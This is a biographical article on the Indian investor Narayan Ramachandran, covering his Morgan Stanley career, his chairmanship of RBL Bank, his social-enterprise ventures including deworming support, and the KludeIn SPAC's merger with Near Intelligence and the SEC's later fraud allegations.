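# Narayan Ramachandran: career in finance, banking and social enterprise, and his column in Mint

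## Education and career in global finance, to 2010

Narayan Ramachandran is an Indian investor who worked for the American bank Morgan Stanley from 1996 to 2010. For most of that time he managed investments in emerging markets, which are middle-income economies such as India and Brazil. By the end he was running all of the bank's business in India. He later chaired the Indian commercial bank RBL Bank and wrote a column for the Indian business daily Mint. He also co-founded InKlude Labs, which uses business methods for social purposes, and led KludeIn, a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a company that raises money on a stock exchange to merge with a private firm and so take it public.

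Most of the available information on Ramachandran's career comes from company filings and from short biographies on the websites of organisations he worked with or spoke to. The biographies share whole sentences. CFA Institute's *Narayan Ramachandran*, a speaker's page for a conference in India, and The Org's *Narayan Ramachandran*, a staff directory entry, both describe him as "Head and lead portfolio manager" of two Morgan Stanley teams with over $25 billion in assets, so the two pages are really one source. The most exact dates come from the prospectus that KludeIn filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in December 2020; Embarc's *KLUDEIN I ACQUISITION CORP* reprints its biographies of the company's officers. A company is legally responsible for what it tells investors in a prospectus, so this is better evidence than a speaker's page. But KludeIn was writing about its own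 chairman at least ten years after the events, and one important date in the prospectus conflicts with what Morgan Stanley announced at the time.

Ramachandran earned a degree in chemical engineering, with distinction, from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, then a master's degree in business administration from the University of Michigan. He also holds the Chartered Financial Analyst designation, a professional qualification that centres on valuing shares and bonds and managing portfolios of them.

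Sources give less detail about his early jobs. CFA Institute and The Org both say he started at Goldman Sachs, the New York investment bank, but give no date or job title. He then became a managing director at Rogers Casey, an American firm that advised institutions on their investments, and left for Morgan Stanley in 1996. When Morgan Stanley (2007) promoted him in October of that year, it said he had 20 years of investment experience, which puts the start of his career at about 1987 and leaves about nine years for Goldman Sachs and Rogers Casey together. The bank's note on him mentioned Rogers Casey but not Goldman Sachs. Takshashila's *Narayan Ramachandran*, a page by the Bangalore think tank he co-founded, describes the whole period as over 20 years on Wall Street, mostly at Morgan Stanley. That fits if "Wall Street" means the industry, since he spent a good part of the period in Singapore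 and Mumbai.

### Managing emerging-market portfolios

Ramachandran led the Global Emerging Markets and Global Asset Allocation teams at Morgan Stanley Investment Management, the bank's fund management arm, from March 2001 to July 2006, according to the dates in the prospectus. He probably shared the job for at least the last part of that period. The bank's 2007 announcement called him "Global Head of Emerging Markets" in the main text but "Global Co-Head", working from Singapore, in the biographical note underneath, which is more specific. The figure of over $25 billion covers both teams and comes only from sources on his own side.

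An emerging-market portfolio manager buys shares in these countries for clients such as pension funds and governments, and tries to earn more than an index of the same markets. The manager decides how much to invest in each country and which companies to hold there. A later Morgan Stanley fact sheet, from when Ruchir Sharma was lead manager of the emerging-markets strategy, gives an idea of how tightly the bank limited those decisions. The team followed 25 to 30 countries and measured itself against the MSCI Emerging Markets Index, a standard basket of shares from these markets. Its holdings could differ from the index by up to five percentage points in any one country, ten in any industry and three in any company. So if India made up 8 per cent of the index, the fund could hold between 3 and 13 per cent there. If it held 12 per cent and Indian shares beat the index by ten points over the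 year, the extra four per cent in India would have put the fund 0.4 points ahead.

Picking the countries with the fastest growth is not enough to earn good returns, because other investors can see the growth too and pay for it in advance. *Emerging Markets Equities An Introduction* (2014), a guide from the American investment adviser Cambridge Associates, recommends buying into countries with good long-term prospects when their multiples are relatively low. A multiple is the price of a share, or of a whole market, divided by its yearly earnings. If a market's earnings grow by 10 per cent in a year while its multiple falls from 20 to 16, the investor loses 12 per cent.

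Morgan Stanley's team took a similar approach. It put extra money into countries whose economic, social and political conditions were improving faster than share prices reflected. Sharma, then a senior manager on both the emerging-markets and asset-allocation portfolios, told the Indian financial daily Business Standard (2003) that the approach rested on "valuations, dynamics and sentiment". Ramachandran, who was leading the same teams at the time, presumably agreed.

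Clients put up with the sharper swings of emerging markets partly because shares there do not move closely with shares in rich countries, so a portfolio holding both is steadier than either alone. Cambridge Associates says this does not hold in short crises, such as those of October 1987 and August 1998. Ramachandran faced another such crisis in 2008, when he was in a different job.

It is hard to tell how good Ramachandran was at managing portfolios, because his biographies do not include his annual returns against the index, which are the real test. The size of a fund reflects the clients' trust and the bank's sales force as much as the manager's skill.

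### Running Morgan Stanley in India

Ramachandran moved to Mumbai in 2006 to head Morgan Stanley Investment Management in India, and the bank named him chief executive and country head on 10 October 2007. The KludeIn prospectus describes him as "head of Morgan Stanley in India" from July 2006, which seems to be about fifteen months too early; it most likely combined his two Indian jobs. Until the October 2007 appointment, the bank described him as its head of investment management there. Rajesh Abraham's *Morgan Stanley to enter new businesses in India* reported in March 2007 that the bank expected to appoint a chief executive for India "in the next few months". FinanceAsia's *Morgan Stanley India appoints Nayak as country head* also reported in 2010 that he first moved to India for the funds business and took the top job a year later.

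The date matters because the largest event at Morgan Stanley India in these years fell in between. For seven years the bank had done most of its Indian business through joint ventures with JM Financial, Nimesh Kampani's Mumbai firm. In February 2007 the two companies announced that they would part (Morgan Stanley 2007). Morgan Stanley agreed to pay $445 million for JM's 49 per cent of the business that traded and researched shares for large investors. JM agreed to pay $20 million for Morgan Stanley's 49 per cent of the rest, which covered investment banking, fixed income (bonds and similar debt) and retail broking. Those prices valued the share-trading business at about $908 million and everything else at about $41 million, although in a swap like this each price may mean little on its own. About 100 employees went to Morgan Stanley and 600 stayed with Kampani, according to Business Standard's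 *Morgan, JM snap 7-year ties*.

Kampani told reporters that the split was Morgan Stanley's decision and that the bank had been talking of one for two or three years. If he was right, the talk began before Ramachandran moved to Mumbai. Other American banks were also separating from their Indian partners. Merrill Lynch had bought out most of its partner's stake in December 2005, and Goldman Sachs had left its partner in March 2006. Morgan Stanley did not mention Ramachandran in its announcement, and no report connects him with the negotiations. The only link the evidence shows is that he ran one of the businesses that the bank already owned outright and meant to combine with the share-trading arm.

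Ramachandran took over after the split had left Morgan Stanley with no investment bankers in India and no licence of its own for the work, as FinanceAsia reported in October 2007. Its bankers abroad still handled some international deals for Indian clients, including a $2 billion share offering by the metals producer Sterlite Industries. In June the bank had hired four people from JM's investment-banking business, including its head, despite the no-poaching agreement that Business Standard had described in February. Morgan Stanley received the licence in October and announced it together with Ramachandran's promotion.

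A country head is the executive responsible for all of an international firm's businesses in one country. The job involves dealing with licences and regulators, hiring, and getting separate departments to act as one firm, and it has little in common with choosing shares. The country head also shares authority. When Ramachandran's successor took over in 2010, FinanceAsia wrote that every Morgan Stanley business in India reported both to the country head and to its own global head. Owen Thomas, then the bank's chief executive for Asia, emphasised the successor's contacts among officials and regulators, which someone who had spent much of his career overseas could hardly match.

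"Investment banker" is a poor label for Ramachandran. Investment bankers advise companies on mergers and help them sell shares and bonds. For about 28 months he was responsible for people who did this work, but on the day of his promotion the bank put Aisha de Sequeira, who had worked on mergers in New York since 1995, in charge of the investment-banking division itself. He spent his other eleven years or so at Morgan Stanley managing investments, or managing the people who did. Journalists have tended to describe him by the shorter, more prestigious job. FinanceAsia called him a veteran Morgan Stanley banker, and Kalesh and Antony of Bloomberg, in a 2021 article on KludeIn, introduced him as the former head of Morgan Stanley India.

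Ramachandran stayed involved in investment management after his promotion. In December 2007 Morgan Stanley (2007) quoted him welcoming two new fund managers and stating the aim of becoming a leading fund company in India. The bank was still some way from that aim, with about 43.8 billion rupees (roughly $1 billion) in its Indian mutual funds at the end of the year, a small fraction of what he had overseen from Singapore. Morgan Stanley (2008) named Anthony Heredia as his successor in the investment-management post only in June 2008. By then the funds arm had opened nine branch offices in twelve months, and a private equity team, which buys stakes in companies directly, had started work in May. Ramachandran listed the bank's Indian businesses that month, ranging from share trading and research to real estate and infrastructure.

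### The financial crisis and his departure

Three months later, in September 2008, the crisis reached his employer. Morgan Stanley gave up its status as an investment bank and became a bank holding company, and the Japanese bank Mitsubishi UFJ agreed to take a stake of up to 20 per cent. Business Today's *Hello Dalal Street* (2008) reported that foreign institutions had sold $8.6 billion of Indian shares since the start of the year, so emerging markets were failing to protect diversified investors when they needed it. Ramachandran, whose position as country head left him little room to say otherwise, told the magazine that the strategic importance of emerging markets had "only increased" since the trouble in the West began.

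He gave more detail in an interview with Priya Nadkarni, *'Downturn an opportunity to capture Indian market'*, published in Business Standard on 17 October. He told her that the number of employees in India had doubled in 18 months. That period began in about April 2007, just after the split from JM, when the base was low and he was not yet in charge. The bank had also bought a non-banking finance company, which can lend without a bank's licence, and invested $100 million of capital in it. It was using this company for its bond business and to manage rich clients' money. He said the bank might apply to the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, for a full banking licence, but pointed out that it could have done so before the crisis too.

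He said the slowdown had not changed the bank's strategy, but that tactically it was going "one step slower". The private equity teams had become very choosy about price. Nadkarni reminded him that some months earlier he had forecast a bull market in India for the following year, and asked if he still expected it. He answered that he believed in a long-term bull market, with the economy growing at 7 to 7.5 per cent a year and company earnings at 15 per cent, and he called the downturn a once-in-a-lifetime chance for investors who had missed India earlier. This was an emerging-market investor's argument, that good prospects were available at a lower price, and it did not answer the question about the following year.

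On 28 January 2010 Morgan Stanley announced that Ramachandran would step down the next month to pursue "personal interests in entrepreneurship and public service", according to a PTI report in Business Standard, *Morgan Stanley India head to resign* (2010). Domain-b's *N Ramchandran to quit as Morgan Stanley's India CEO* (2010) cited Business Week as reporting that he would work with non-governmental organisations to influence policy, so that more people could get financial services. He stayed on as a senior adviser, chiefly for the wealth-management business.

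Morgan Stanley replaced Ramachandran with P. Jayendra Nayak, who had headed the Indian lender Axis Bank for nine years and was due to start on 5 April, according to Business Standard's *Nayak to head Morgan Stanley India*. FinanceAsia reported that Morgan Stanley was by then active in India in private equity, infrastructure, wealth management and the sale of new shares. Much of this business dates from Ramachandran's time as country head, but the bank had announced its plan to build it eight months before he got the job.

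## Director and chairman of RBL Bank

Ramachandran joined the board of Ratnakar Bank, a small provincial lender, on 20 May 2010, about three months after he left Morgan Stanley. He served for eight years, a little under half of them as chairman. By the time he left, the bank had changed its name to RBL Bank, listed its shares and increased its loans more than thirtyfold.

### Ratnakar Bank in 2010

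Ratnakar Bank dates from 1943 and was based in Kolhapur, a city in southern Maharashtra. It lent mostly to local traders, small businesses and farmers. Asiamoney's *India banking*, a 2019 profile of the bank, reports deposits of $238 million and a profit of $2.86 million for the year to March 2010. The bank had fewer than 100 branches, its staff did everything by hand, and some of their wages were overdue. Asiamoney wrote that it was not in financial trouble, but Vishwavir Ahuja, who took it over, remembered "financial difficulties and union problems". In Business Today's *Quantum Leap*, he said that 3 to 4 per cent of its loans were bad when he arrived.

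Some bankers and investors expected Ratnakar to merge with the microfinance group Basix, and others expected a local property company to buy it. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which supervises the country's commercial banks, ruled out the property company. The chief executive, Subhash Kutte, was near the end of his term. Ahuja, who had spent 28 years at Bank of America and run its Indian business, replaced him. Ahuja hired experienced people from foreign banks and larger Indian ones, including Rajeev Ahuja (no relation) from Citi.

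The board changed as well. RBL Bank's *Red Herring Prospectus* (2016), the document with which it later offered shares to the public, gives the date on which each director joined. Ahuja and Girish Godbole, a former India director of Save the Children Canada, arrived in February 2010, Ramachandran in May, and Vimal Bhandari, previously country head of the Dutch financial company Aegon, in September. Ahuja became chief executive at the end of June. (The prospectus has 3 June in one place, but RBL Bank's *72nd Annual Report 2014-15* (2015) has 30 June, and his later terms all began on that day.)

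Ramachandran was therefore on the board before the new chief executive started work. Vivriti Capital, an Indian lender where he was an independent director, describes him as one of the "founding team members" who led the bank's transformation, and the timing gives this some support. Asiamoney's account of the transformation focused on Ahuja and the managers he hired, and did not mention Ramachandran.

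### The chairman's job

Ramachandran's full title was non-executive part-time chairman, meaning that he led RBL Bank's board and oversaw the management but did not run the bank day to day. Ahuja ran the bank, leading the staff and making lending and investment decisions within his limits, while the board approved strategy, senior appointments and the largest loans. The post left Ramachandran time for other work, and in August 2016 he sat on the boards of eight other companies and foundations.

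Under Indian law, a bank needs the RBI's approval to appoint or reappoint a part-time chairman or any full-time director, and to set or change their pay. Every director must also meet the RBI's "fit and proper" criteria. The RBI can also appoint an additional director to a bank's board. When RBL Bank published its prospectus, its board included one such director, Rajesh Kumar, a general manager at the RBI.

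In the year to March 2016 the bank paid Ramachandran Rs 1.98 million (about $30,000) and Ahuja Rs 16.58 million. Ahuja also owned 2.7 per cent of the bank, worth a little over $30 million when it listed, according to Asiamoney, while non-executive directors received no stock options. Ahuja therefore had far more to gain from fast growth than Ramachandran, who as chairman was supposed to oversee it.

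Ramachandran's salary of Rs 1.5 million a year began only in September 2015. The bank had listed him as an independent director in its annual report that spring, but it classed him as non-independent in its 2016 prospectus, possibly because of the salary.

Much of a bank board's work happens in committees, and Ramachandran chaired several at RBL. The bank's *75th Annual Report 2017-18* (2018) lists him as chairman, until July 2017, of the investment and credit committee, which approved loans too large for management to grant alone. He then took over the risk committee from Ahuja, whose chairmanship of it had been odd because he was also the chief executive pushing for rapid growth. Ramachandran also chaired the committee for raising capital. In his last full financial year he attended six of the eight board meetings, all four risk committee meetings and five of the eight credit committee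 meetings.

### Eight years as a director, less than four as chairman

Ramachandran was on the board of RBL Bank for eight years and was its chairman for about three years and ten months of that time. Vivriti Capital wrongly credits him with "a full 8-year term as Chairman".

The prospectus and the 2014-15 annual report cite a letter of 18 November 2014 in which the RBI approved Ramachandran as chairman for two years, backdated to 22 July 2014. He succeeded Kutte, the former chief executive. According to a biography of Kutte from Centrum, a Mumbai financial group, Kutte was non-executive chairman for his last four years at the bank and retired in 2014. He therefore held the chair for most of the period that Vivriti assigns to Ramachandran.

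In June 2016 the board extended Ramachandran's term to 19 May 2018, and the next month it asked the RBI to approve the extension. The RBI presumably did, because the 2017-18 annual report lists him as chairman until that day. He had joined the board on 20 May 2010 and had to leave after eight years. The Banking Regulation Act limits a director to eight continuous years on a bank's board, as Board Stewardship's *RBL Bank Reappoints Ranjana Agarwal As Independent Director* explains in connection with a later retirement. Godbole, who had joined three months before Ramachandran, reached the same limit in February 2018. There is no sign that Ramachandran's departure had anything to do with his performance or a disagreement.

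His successor was Prakash Chandra, a retired head of India's direct tax board, who had been a director since 2016.

### Growth, capital and the 2016 listing

Ahuja told Business Today in early 2018 that the bank's loans had risen from Rs 1,200 crore to Rs 37,000 crore in seven years. A crore is ten million, so the second figure is 370 billion rupees, or between $5 billion and $6 billion. His account agrees with the figures in the annual reports:

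| At or in the year to March | Loans (Rs crore) | Deposits (Rs crore) | Net profit (Rs crore) | Bad loans (% of loans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,905 | 2,042 | 12 | 1.12 |
| 2014 | 9,835 | 11,599 | 93 | 0.79 |
| 2016 | 21,229 | 24,349 | 292 | 0.98 |
| 2018 | 40,268 | 43,902 | 635 | 1.40 |

The bank's loans grew fastest before Ramachandran became chairman. They grew by about 73 per cent a year between March 2011 and March 2014, from a very low base, and by about 42 per cent a year over the next four years.

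Growth this fast helps make the bad-loan figures look good, because a new loan usually takes a year or two to go bad. Almost half of the March 2018 loan book had been added in the previous two years. Bad loans at that date came to roughly Rs 565 crore, which was 1.4 per cent of the whole book but about 2.7 per cent of the March 2016 book, whose loans had had time to go bad.

A bank that lends more needs more capital to absorb possible losses. RBL Bank's capital fell from 56 per cent of its risk-weighted assets in March 2011, just after new investors put money in, to 13 per cent in March 2016. Ahuja counted six capital raisings in seven years, and the annual reports and prospectus match his count. Investors including the housing lender HDFC and the American firm Norwest put in more than Rs 700 crore in 2010-11. The World Bank's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation, joined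 a round of Rs 376 crore two years later, and the British government's CDC Group joined one of Rs 328 crore in 2013-14. The other three raisings came while Ramachandran was chairman: Rs 488 crore from a private sale of shares before the listing, the listing itself, and Rs 1,680 crore in the summer of 2017.

The bank had hoped to list in 2015, but questions from the securities regulator and a weak market delayed it. It listed on 31 August 2016 at Rs 225 a share, according to *RBL Bank Limited*, Citigroup's record of the sale. Citigroup and Morgan Stanley's Indian arm were among the banks that managed the offer, which was worth Rs 1,213 crore. About Rs 380 crore of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Investors bid for some 70 times the shares available, and the price closed 33 per cent higher on the first day. A year later the bank sold new shares at Rs 515 each.

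### Credit cards and microfinance

Two new businesses account for part of the growth. In 2013, when Ramachandran was a director but not yet chairman, the bank bought Royal Bank of Scotland's credit-card, mortgage and business-banking operations in India. The purchase included about 90,000 credit cards, and the bank later found partners to sell more, notably the consumer lender Bajaj Finance. In Ramachandran's last financial year, the number of cards tripled from 243,000 to 759,000.

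The other new business was microfinance, small loans to people with low incomes, usually without collateral. Many of the borrowers are women in groups whose members guarantee one another's loans. RBL Bank started the business in 2011 and reached many customers through business correspondents, the Indian term for agents that find borrowers and collect repayments for a bank. It raised its stake in one of these agents, Swadhaar FinServe, from about 30 to 60 per cent in 2017-18 and bought the rest in June 2018, a month after Ramachandran left. By then Swadhaar had 331 branches in 16 states. Micro-loans made up 13 per cent of the bank's lending in March 2018, according to Asiamoney.

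When he left Morgan Stanley, Ramachandran reportedly wanted to help more people get financial services, and this is the part of RBL Bank closest to that aim. He may well have encouraged it, but Asiamoney credited the idea to the executives, who saw that mobile phones and India's new digital identity scheme would make poor families cheaper to reach.

### The RBI's intervention

The bank kept growing at first without him. RBL Bank (2019) reported loans of Rs 54,308 crore and a profit of Rs 867 crore for the year to March 2019. *The story behind the choice of RBL Bank CEO*, by the banking columnist Tamal Bandyopadhyay (Business Standard, June 2022), is the fullest account of what went wrong afterwards. He described the bank as "a story of limitless ambition for growth", not a victim of fraud. From the 2019–20 financial year, the RBI worried that the bank relied too much on large deposits, which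 can be withdrawn quickly, and made too many loans without collateral. Credit cards were about a fifth of its lending, the highest share in the industry. About Rs 2,000 crore of corporate loans had also gone bad.

In 2021 the RBI gave Ahuja only one more year as chief executive. In December it refused to extend his tenure further and put an additional director on the board, and Ahuja went on leave in protest. Some large depositors withdrew their money. The bank had had an RBI director for at least part of Ramachandran's chairmanship without any alarm, but this appointment coincided with the exit of Ahuja, who had built the business.

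The bank lost Rs 75 crore in the year to March 2022, when Indian banks overall made record profits. It had an operating profit of about Rs 2,745 crore but set aside Rs 2,820 crore, mostly for bad loans. In June 2022 the RBI chose R. Subramaniakumar, a former head of the state-owned Indian Overseas Bank, as chief executive. He was the second name on the board's list, and Bandyopadhyay took the choice as a sign that the RBI lacked confidence in the board. The shares fell 22 per cent in a day to Rs 87.9, well under half the listing price. According to The Morning Context, the new chief executive's task was to increase secured loans to individuals and deposits from ordinary customers. The bank made a profit of Rs 883 crore in the year to March 2023 (RBL Bank, 2023).

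No known source links any of Ramachandran's decisions to this trouble. Bandyopadhyay did not mention him or say when the bank had made the corporate loans that failed. If it made some of them before May 2018, the larger ones probably went through the credit committee that Ramachandran had chaired. Rajeev Ahuja told Asiamoney about one costly loan to a company that turned out to be a fraud, but did not name the company or give a date.

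The weaknesses that worried the RBI already existed in Ramachandran's time. Current and savings accounts, a cheap and stable source of funding, held only 24 per cent of deposits in March 2018, against 35 per cent in March 2022. On that measure the bank's funding was weaker when he left than when the RBI stepped in, although it had been improving. The rush into credit cards and the plan to increase lending by 30 to 35 per cent a year until 2020 also date from his tenure.

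As chairman, Ramachandran shares responsibility for that strategy, and credit for the capital it attracted, with the rest of the board. The loans, the hiring and the daily running of the bank were mainly Ahuja's work, so Ramachandran deserves little of the praise or blame for them. After he left, the board also had more than three years under Chandra to change course before the RBI acted.

### The Emirates NBD investment

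RBL Bank told investors in 2016 that it had no promoter, the Indian term for a shareholder who controls a company. That changed ten years later through a deal with the Dubai bank Emirates NBD, which agreed in October 2025 to buy up to 60 per cent of RBL for as much as Rs 26,850 crore (about $3 billion), the largest cross-border investment in an Indian private bank. In *'Emirates NBD Is In RBL For 15-20 Years'* (Panda, 2025), Subramaniakumar said he wanted to use the money to expand from 569 branches to between 1,000 and 1,200, and to double the bank's market share to about 1 per cent.

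The final amount was Rs 26,016 crore, at Rs 280 a share, according to RBL Bank's *Directors Report*. Emirates NBD took its 60 per cent and became the promoter, and five of its executives joined the board on 18 June 2026, according to Board Stewardship's *RBL Bank Appoints Five Non-Independent Directors To Board; Two Directors Resign*. The share price was 24 per cent above the price in the 2016 listing, a poor return for ten years. It was also only a little over half what investors had paid in 2017, when Ramachandran chaired the committee that raised the money.

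## Unitus Capital, InKlude Labs and KludeIn

After leaving Morgan Stanley, Ramachandran took a leading role in three ventures besides RBL Bank. Unitus Capital raises money for companies that serve poor customers. InKlude Labs helps social organisations grow and is best known for helping to treat Indian schoolchildren for worms. KludeIn, a SPAC, merged with the data company Near Intelligence in March 2023, less than nine months before Near went bankrupt.

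### Unitus Capital

Unitus Capital is a small investment bank in Bangalore. Gust, a website where young companies look for investors, has an entry titled *Unitus Capital* that lists the firm's fields as microfinance, renewable energy, health care, education and affordable housing. The entry also lists 20 employees and operations in Bangalore, Beijing, Singapore, New York and Sydney.

Ramachandran was co-chairman of Unitus Capital, together with Chester Woolley. Gust names Eric Savage, Abhijit Ray and Kylie Charlton as co-founders. CFA Institute and a Times of India profile, excerpted in Takshashila Institution's *Narayan Ramachandran featured in the Times of India*, also call Ramachandran co-chairman, but none of the three sources lists him as a founder. CFA Institute's description of the firm as "India's largest social enterprise bank" could mislead, because Unitus Capital advises companies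 and finds investors for them but does not take deposits as RBL Bank does.

An investment bank of this kind starts by working out how much money a company needs and whether it should borrow or sell shares. It then prepares financial forecasts, estimates what the company is worth, approaches investors and helps negotiate the terms. Its fee is usually a percentage of the money raised.

Selling shares often matters most for a microfinance lender, because banks will lend it only a certain multiple of its shareholders' money. An imaginary lender with $2 million from shareholders that can borrow four times that amount can make $10 million in loans. If the investment bank finds an investor to buy $3 million of new shares, the lender can borrow another $12 million and raise its lending to $25 million. At $200 a loan, that is 75,000 more borrowers. If the two sides agree that the lender was worth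 $6 million before the deal, the new investor owns a third of it afterwards.

A 3 per cent fee on that sale of shares would be $90,000. A $300 million deal would earn a hundred times as much for far less than a hundred times the work, so large investment banks have little reason to take on such small clients. A specialist firm can serve them, but its fee still depends on how much money it raises, whether or not the borrowers end up better off.

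Ramachandran also sat on the boards of companies like those Unitus Capital serves. According to the Times of India profile, he had been a director of the microfinance lender Janalakshmi since March 2010 and was on the board of Arghyam, a trust run by the philanthropist Rohini Nilekani. CFA Institute says he also chaired Vivriti Asset Management, Caspian Debt and UC Inclusive Credit, which all provide credit in markets that banks serve poorly.

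### InKlude Labs and the deworming programme

Ramachandran co-founded and chaired InKlude Labs. Its chief executive, Sriram Raghavan, had earlier started Comat Technologies, which delivered information services to rural India. InKlude sought to help social programmes that already had good evidence behind them reach many more people. That work consists mostly of training, management, monitoring and dealing with governments.

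Deworming suited this approach. Parasitic worms in the gut can cause anaemia and malnutrition, and a cheap pill clears most of them. The pill is safe for children without worms, so a school can treat every child without testing first. Raghavan (2012), in *17 million lives, one child at a time*, wrote that a programme in the state of Bihar had treated 17 million children in 67,000 schools the year before. He credited the state's education and health departments, working with the charity Deworm the World. InKlude was linked to the programme through an affiliate, the Action Foundation for Social Services, which implemented Deworm the World's programmes in India.

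The Org has a much bolder version, in which InKlude itself "has dewormed 35 million children in 2013", in collaboration with the governments of Bihar, Rajasthan and Delhi. The best independent evidence on this is GiveWell's *Deworm the World Initiative, Led By Evidence Action* (2013), a review by an American organisation that evaluates charities. GiveWell collected the numbers that the states had reported for earlier rounds of treatment:

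| State and year | School-age children (millions) | Younger children (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Bihar, 2011 | 16.8 | none reported |
| Bihar, 2012 | 16.3 | none reported |
| Delhi, 2012 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Rajasthan, 2012 | 7.0 | 3.9 |

The three states together reported treating about 29.8 million children in 2012, so 35 million a year later is believable, but the date is harder to accept. GiveWell counted seven rounds that Deworm the World had supported by October 2013, and none of them can have been in Bihar that year. Delhi and Rajasthan held rounds in October 2013, but they had treated only 13.5 million children between them in 2012. The claim can therefore be right only if Bihar held a round in the last weeks of 2013, or if "2013" means the Indian financial year, which ran to March 2014.

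Even if the number is right, saying that InKlude "dewormed" the children overstates its role. Teachers handed out the pills, and state officials organised the programme and counted the children. Deworm the World encouraged states to start, surveyed how common worms were, helped to design the training and sent monitors to a sample of schools. InKlude's affiliated foundation was part of this supporting work. It may have been the locally registered partner that foreign charities often need in India.

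The costs were divided in much the same way. The four rounds in the table cost about $15.9 million, of which the state governments paid $14.3 million and Deworm the World $1.3 million. The largest item was the treatment day, including the value of school staff's time. The total came to about 35 cents per person treated, and Deworm the World's share to just under 3 cents. Raghavan had asked donors for 2 cents per child, which was roughly what the charity spent but only a small part of the cost of treating a child.

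A small share of the budget can matter a great deal if it persuades a government to act. GiveWell interviewed three officials in Rajasthan, with Deworm the World's staff in the room. Two stressed the importance of the charity's help, and one thought the state could have managed without it. Assam tried a deworming programme on its own in 2010–11 and reported low, conflicting figures, but Punjab went ahead without the charity in 2013. GiveWell concluded that Deworm the World probably made programmes more likely to happen, but was very unlikely to have been necessary for every one.

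GiveWell also had doubts about the counts. Schools reported their numbers to officials, who totalled them and passed them on through several levels, and it was not clear that anyone checked for errors. Monitors in Bihar saw treatment under way in 90 per cent of the schools they visited in 2012. Almost all the pupils they asked later said they had received a pill, but only 67 per cent remembered its colour correctly.

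It is less certain how much the pills improved children's lives than whether children took them. Raghavan described an 11-year-old girl, Rinki, who felt better immediately after treatment. GiveWell found a very strong case that mass treatment reduces infections, but weaker evidence that it improves health or schooling later. The most encouraging study came from Kenya, where infections were heavier. In Bihar, surveys found worms in 67.5 per cent of children tested, but only 9.7 per cent had moderate or heavy infections. The rates for any infection were 15.8 per cent in Delhi and 12.6 per cent in Rajasthan. Both are below the 20 per cent at which the World Health Organization recommends mass treatment, although GiveWell thought the areas appeared to qualify.

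The programme later grew beyond these three states. India held its first National Deworming Day in February 2015 and treated 140 million children in 12 states, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *Deworming children in India*. A year later it treated 270 million in 36 states and territories. The Indian government ran these days with support from Deworm the World. InKlude can reasonably claim to have helped with the state programmes that came before them.

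InKlude's later projects were smaller. CFA Institute says that Ramachandran was "incubating" Asan Cup, a feminine hygiene start-up, and the Centre for Wildlife Studies, a conservation research organisation, though the centre was already well established.

### KludeIn and how a SPAC works

Ramachandran returned to large-scale investing in January 2016 as a general partner and vice chairman of L Catterton Asia, a private equity firm with over $3 billion that specialises in consumer businesses. Embarc dates his departure to December 2019. Raghavan was a partner there for the last 14 months of that period, and the two men also had their own investment business, KludeIn, dating from 2015. They reused the name in 2020 for KludeIn I Acquisition Corp., with Ramachandran as chairman and chief executive and Raghavan as one of two co-presidents.

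A SPAC begins as a company with no business. Its founders, known as sponsors, pay very little for a block of shares, usually about a fifth of the company after it lists. KludeIn was incorporated on 24 September 2020, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2026), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed in its lawsuit over Near.

The SPAC then sells shares to the public, normally at $10 each, and puts the money in a trust account. Buyers also get warrants, which let them buy more shares later at a fixed price, $11.50 in KludeIn's case. Buyers do not know which company they will end up owning, so they are mostly betting on the people in charge. The biographies in KludeIn's prospectus, including Ramachandran's years at Morgan Stanley and L Catterton, were therefore a large part of what it offered investors. KludeIn signed the agreement with its underwriters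 on 6 January 2021, and its shares and warrants began trading on Nasdaq on 11 January, according to the SEC. Embarc's database lists the amount raised as $150 million, but that figure may reflect only an early plan.

After listing, a SPAC usually has 18 to 24 months to find a private company and merge with it. If it fails, it returns the money and the sponsors' shares become worthless, so the sponsors have a strong reason to prefer a mediocre merger to none. KludeIn took 26 months to complete its merger, which suggests that its shareholders had to agree to extend the deadline.

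KludeIn signed its agreement with Near on 18 May 2022. Near collected data on where people go and what they buy, covering an estimated 1.6 billion user IDs in more than 44 countries. The SEC says that KludeIn estimated Near's value at nearly $1 billion. *KludeIn I Acquisition Corp. (INKA) Shareholders Approve Near Deal* (Haddad, 2023) calls it a $754 million deal. The larger figure may be for the combined company, including the cash it hoped to receive.

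Before a SPAC merges, its shareholders can redeem their shares for their part of the trust, roughly $10 a share plus interest. They can do this even if they vote for the merger, and they can keep their warrants. The vote is therefore a poor measure of confidence, because a shareholder who doubts the deal can vote yes, take the money and still profit from the warrants if the shares do well. At KludeIn's meeting on 20 March 2023, shareholders cast 4,519,430 votes for the merger and 23,866 against.

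The redemptions give a better idea of what investors thought. KludeIn and Near did not disclose them with the result of the vote, but the turnout suggests that most of the public shareholders had taken their money out by then. Holders of 4,543,306 shares took part. If KludeIn followed the usual rule that a meeting needs a majority of all shares, it had at most about 9.1 million left, including the sponsors' own. Raising even $150 million at $10 a share would have put 15 million shares in public hands.

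Near Intelligence's (2023) filing after the merger also suggests that little cash was left. Near had borrowed from Blue Torch, which had agreed in November 2022 to lend up to $100 million. On the day of the merger, Blue Torch required that the KludeIn trust and new investors together supply at least $8 million. It also barred Near from spending more than $2 million on merger costs until it had raised $20 million. Cantor Fitzgerald and BTIG, two firms that had worked on the listing and the merger, agreed to take shares in place of about $9 million in cash fees. Their contracts set a minimum share price of $2.06 for calculating the number of shares, which allowed for a fall of about 80 per cent from $10.

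The merger closed on 23 March 2023. A KludeIn subsidiary merged into Near, and each Near share became about 107.66 KludeIn shares. KludeIn then changed its name to Near Intelligence, and the shares began trading under that name the next day. Near became a listed company without its own initial public offering, but it received far less money than a SPAC is meant to provide.

### The collapse of Near and the fraud charges

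On 5 October 2023, Near announced that it might have overstated its revenue and that investors should not rely on its financial statements. The next month its board dismissed the chief executive, Anil Mathews, and the chief financial officer, Rahul Agarwal. Near filed for bankruptcy on 8 December and received approval for a liquidation plan in March 2024.

The SEC alleges that Near had been passing money to its largest customer, the advertising company MobileFuse, and recording it as revenue when it came back. In the first exchange, in May 2021, Near sent MobileFuse an invoice for $1,250,000, and MobileFuse sent Near one for $1,185,569. Near paid first, and MobileFuse then paid Near's invoice in full. Near gained only the difference of $64,431, which was what MobileFuse actually owed for using Near's data, but it recorded the whole $1.25 million as revenue. By the SEC's count, the arrangement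 produced at least $37.3 million of the $138.3 million in revenue that Near reported for 2021, 2022 and the first half of 2023.

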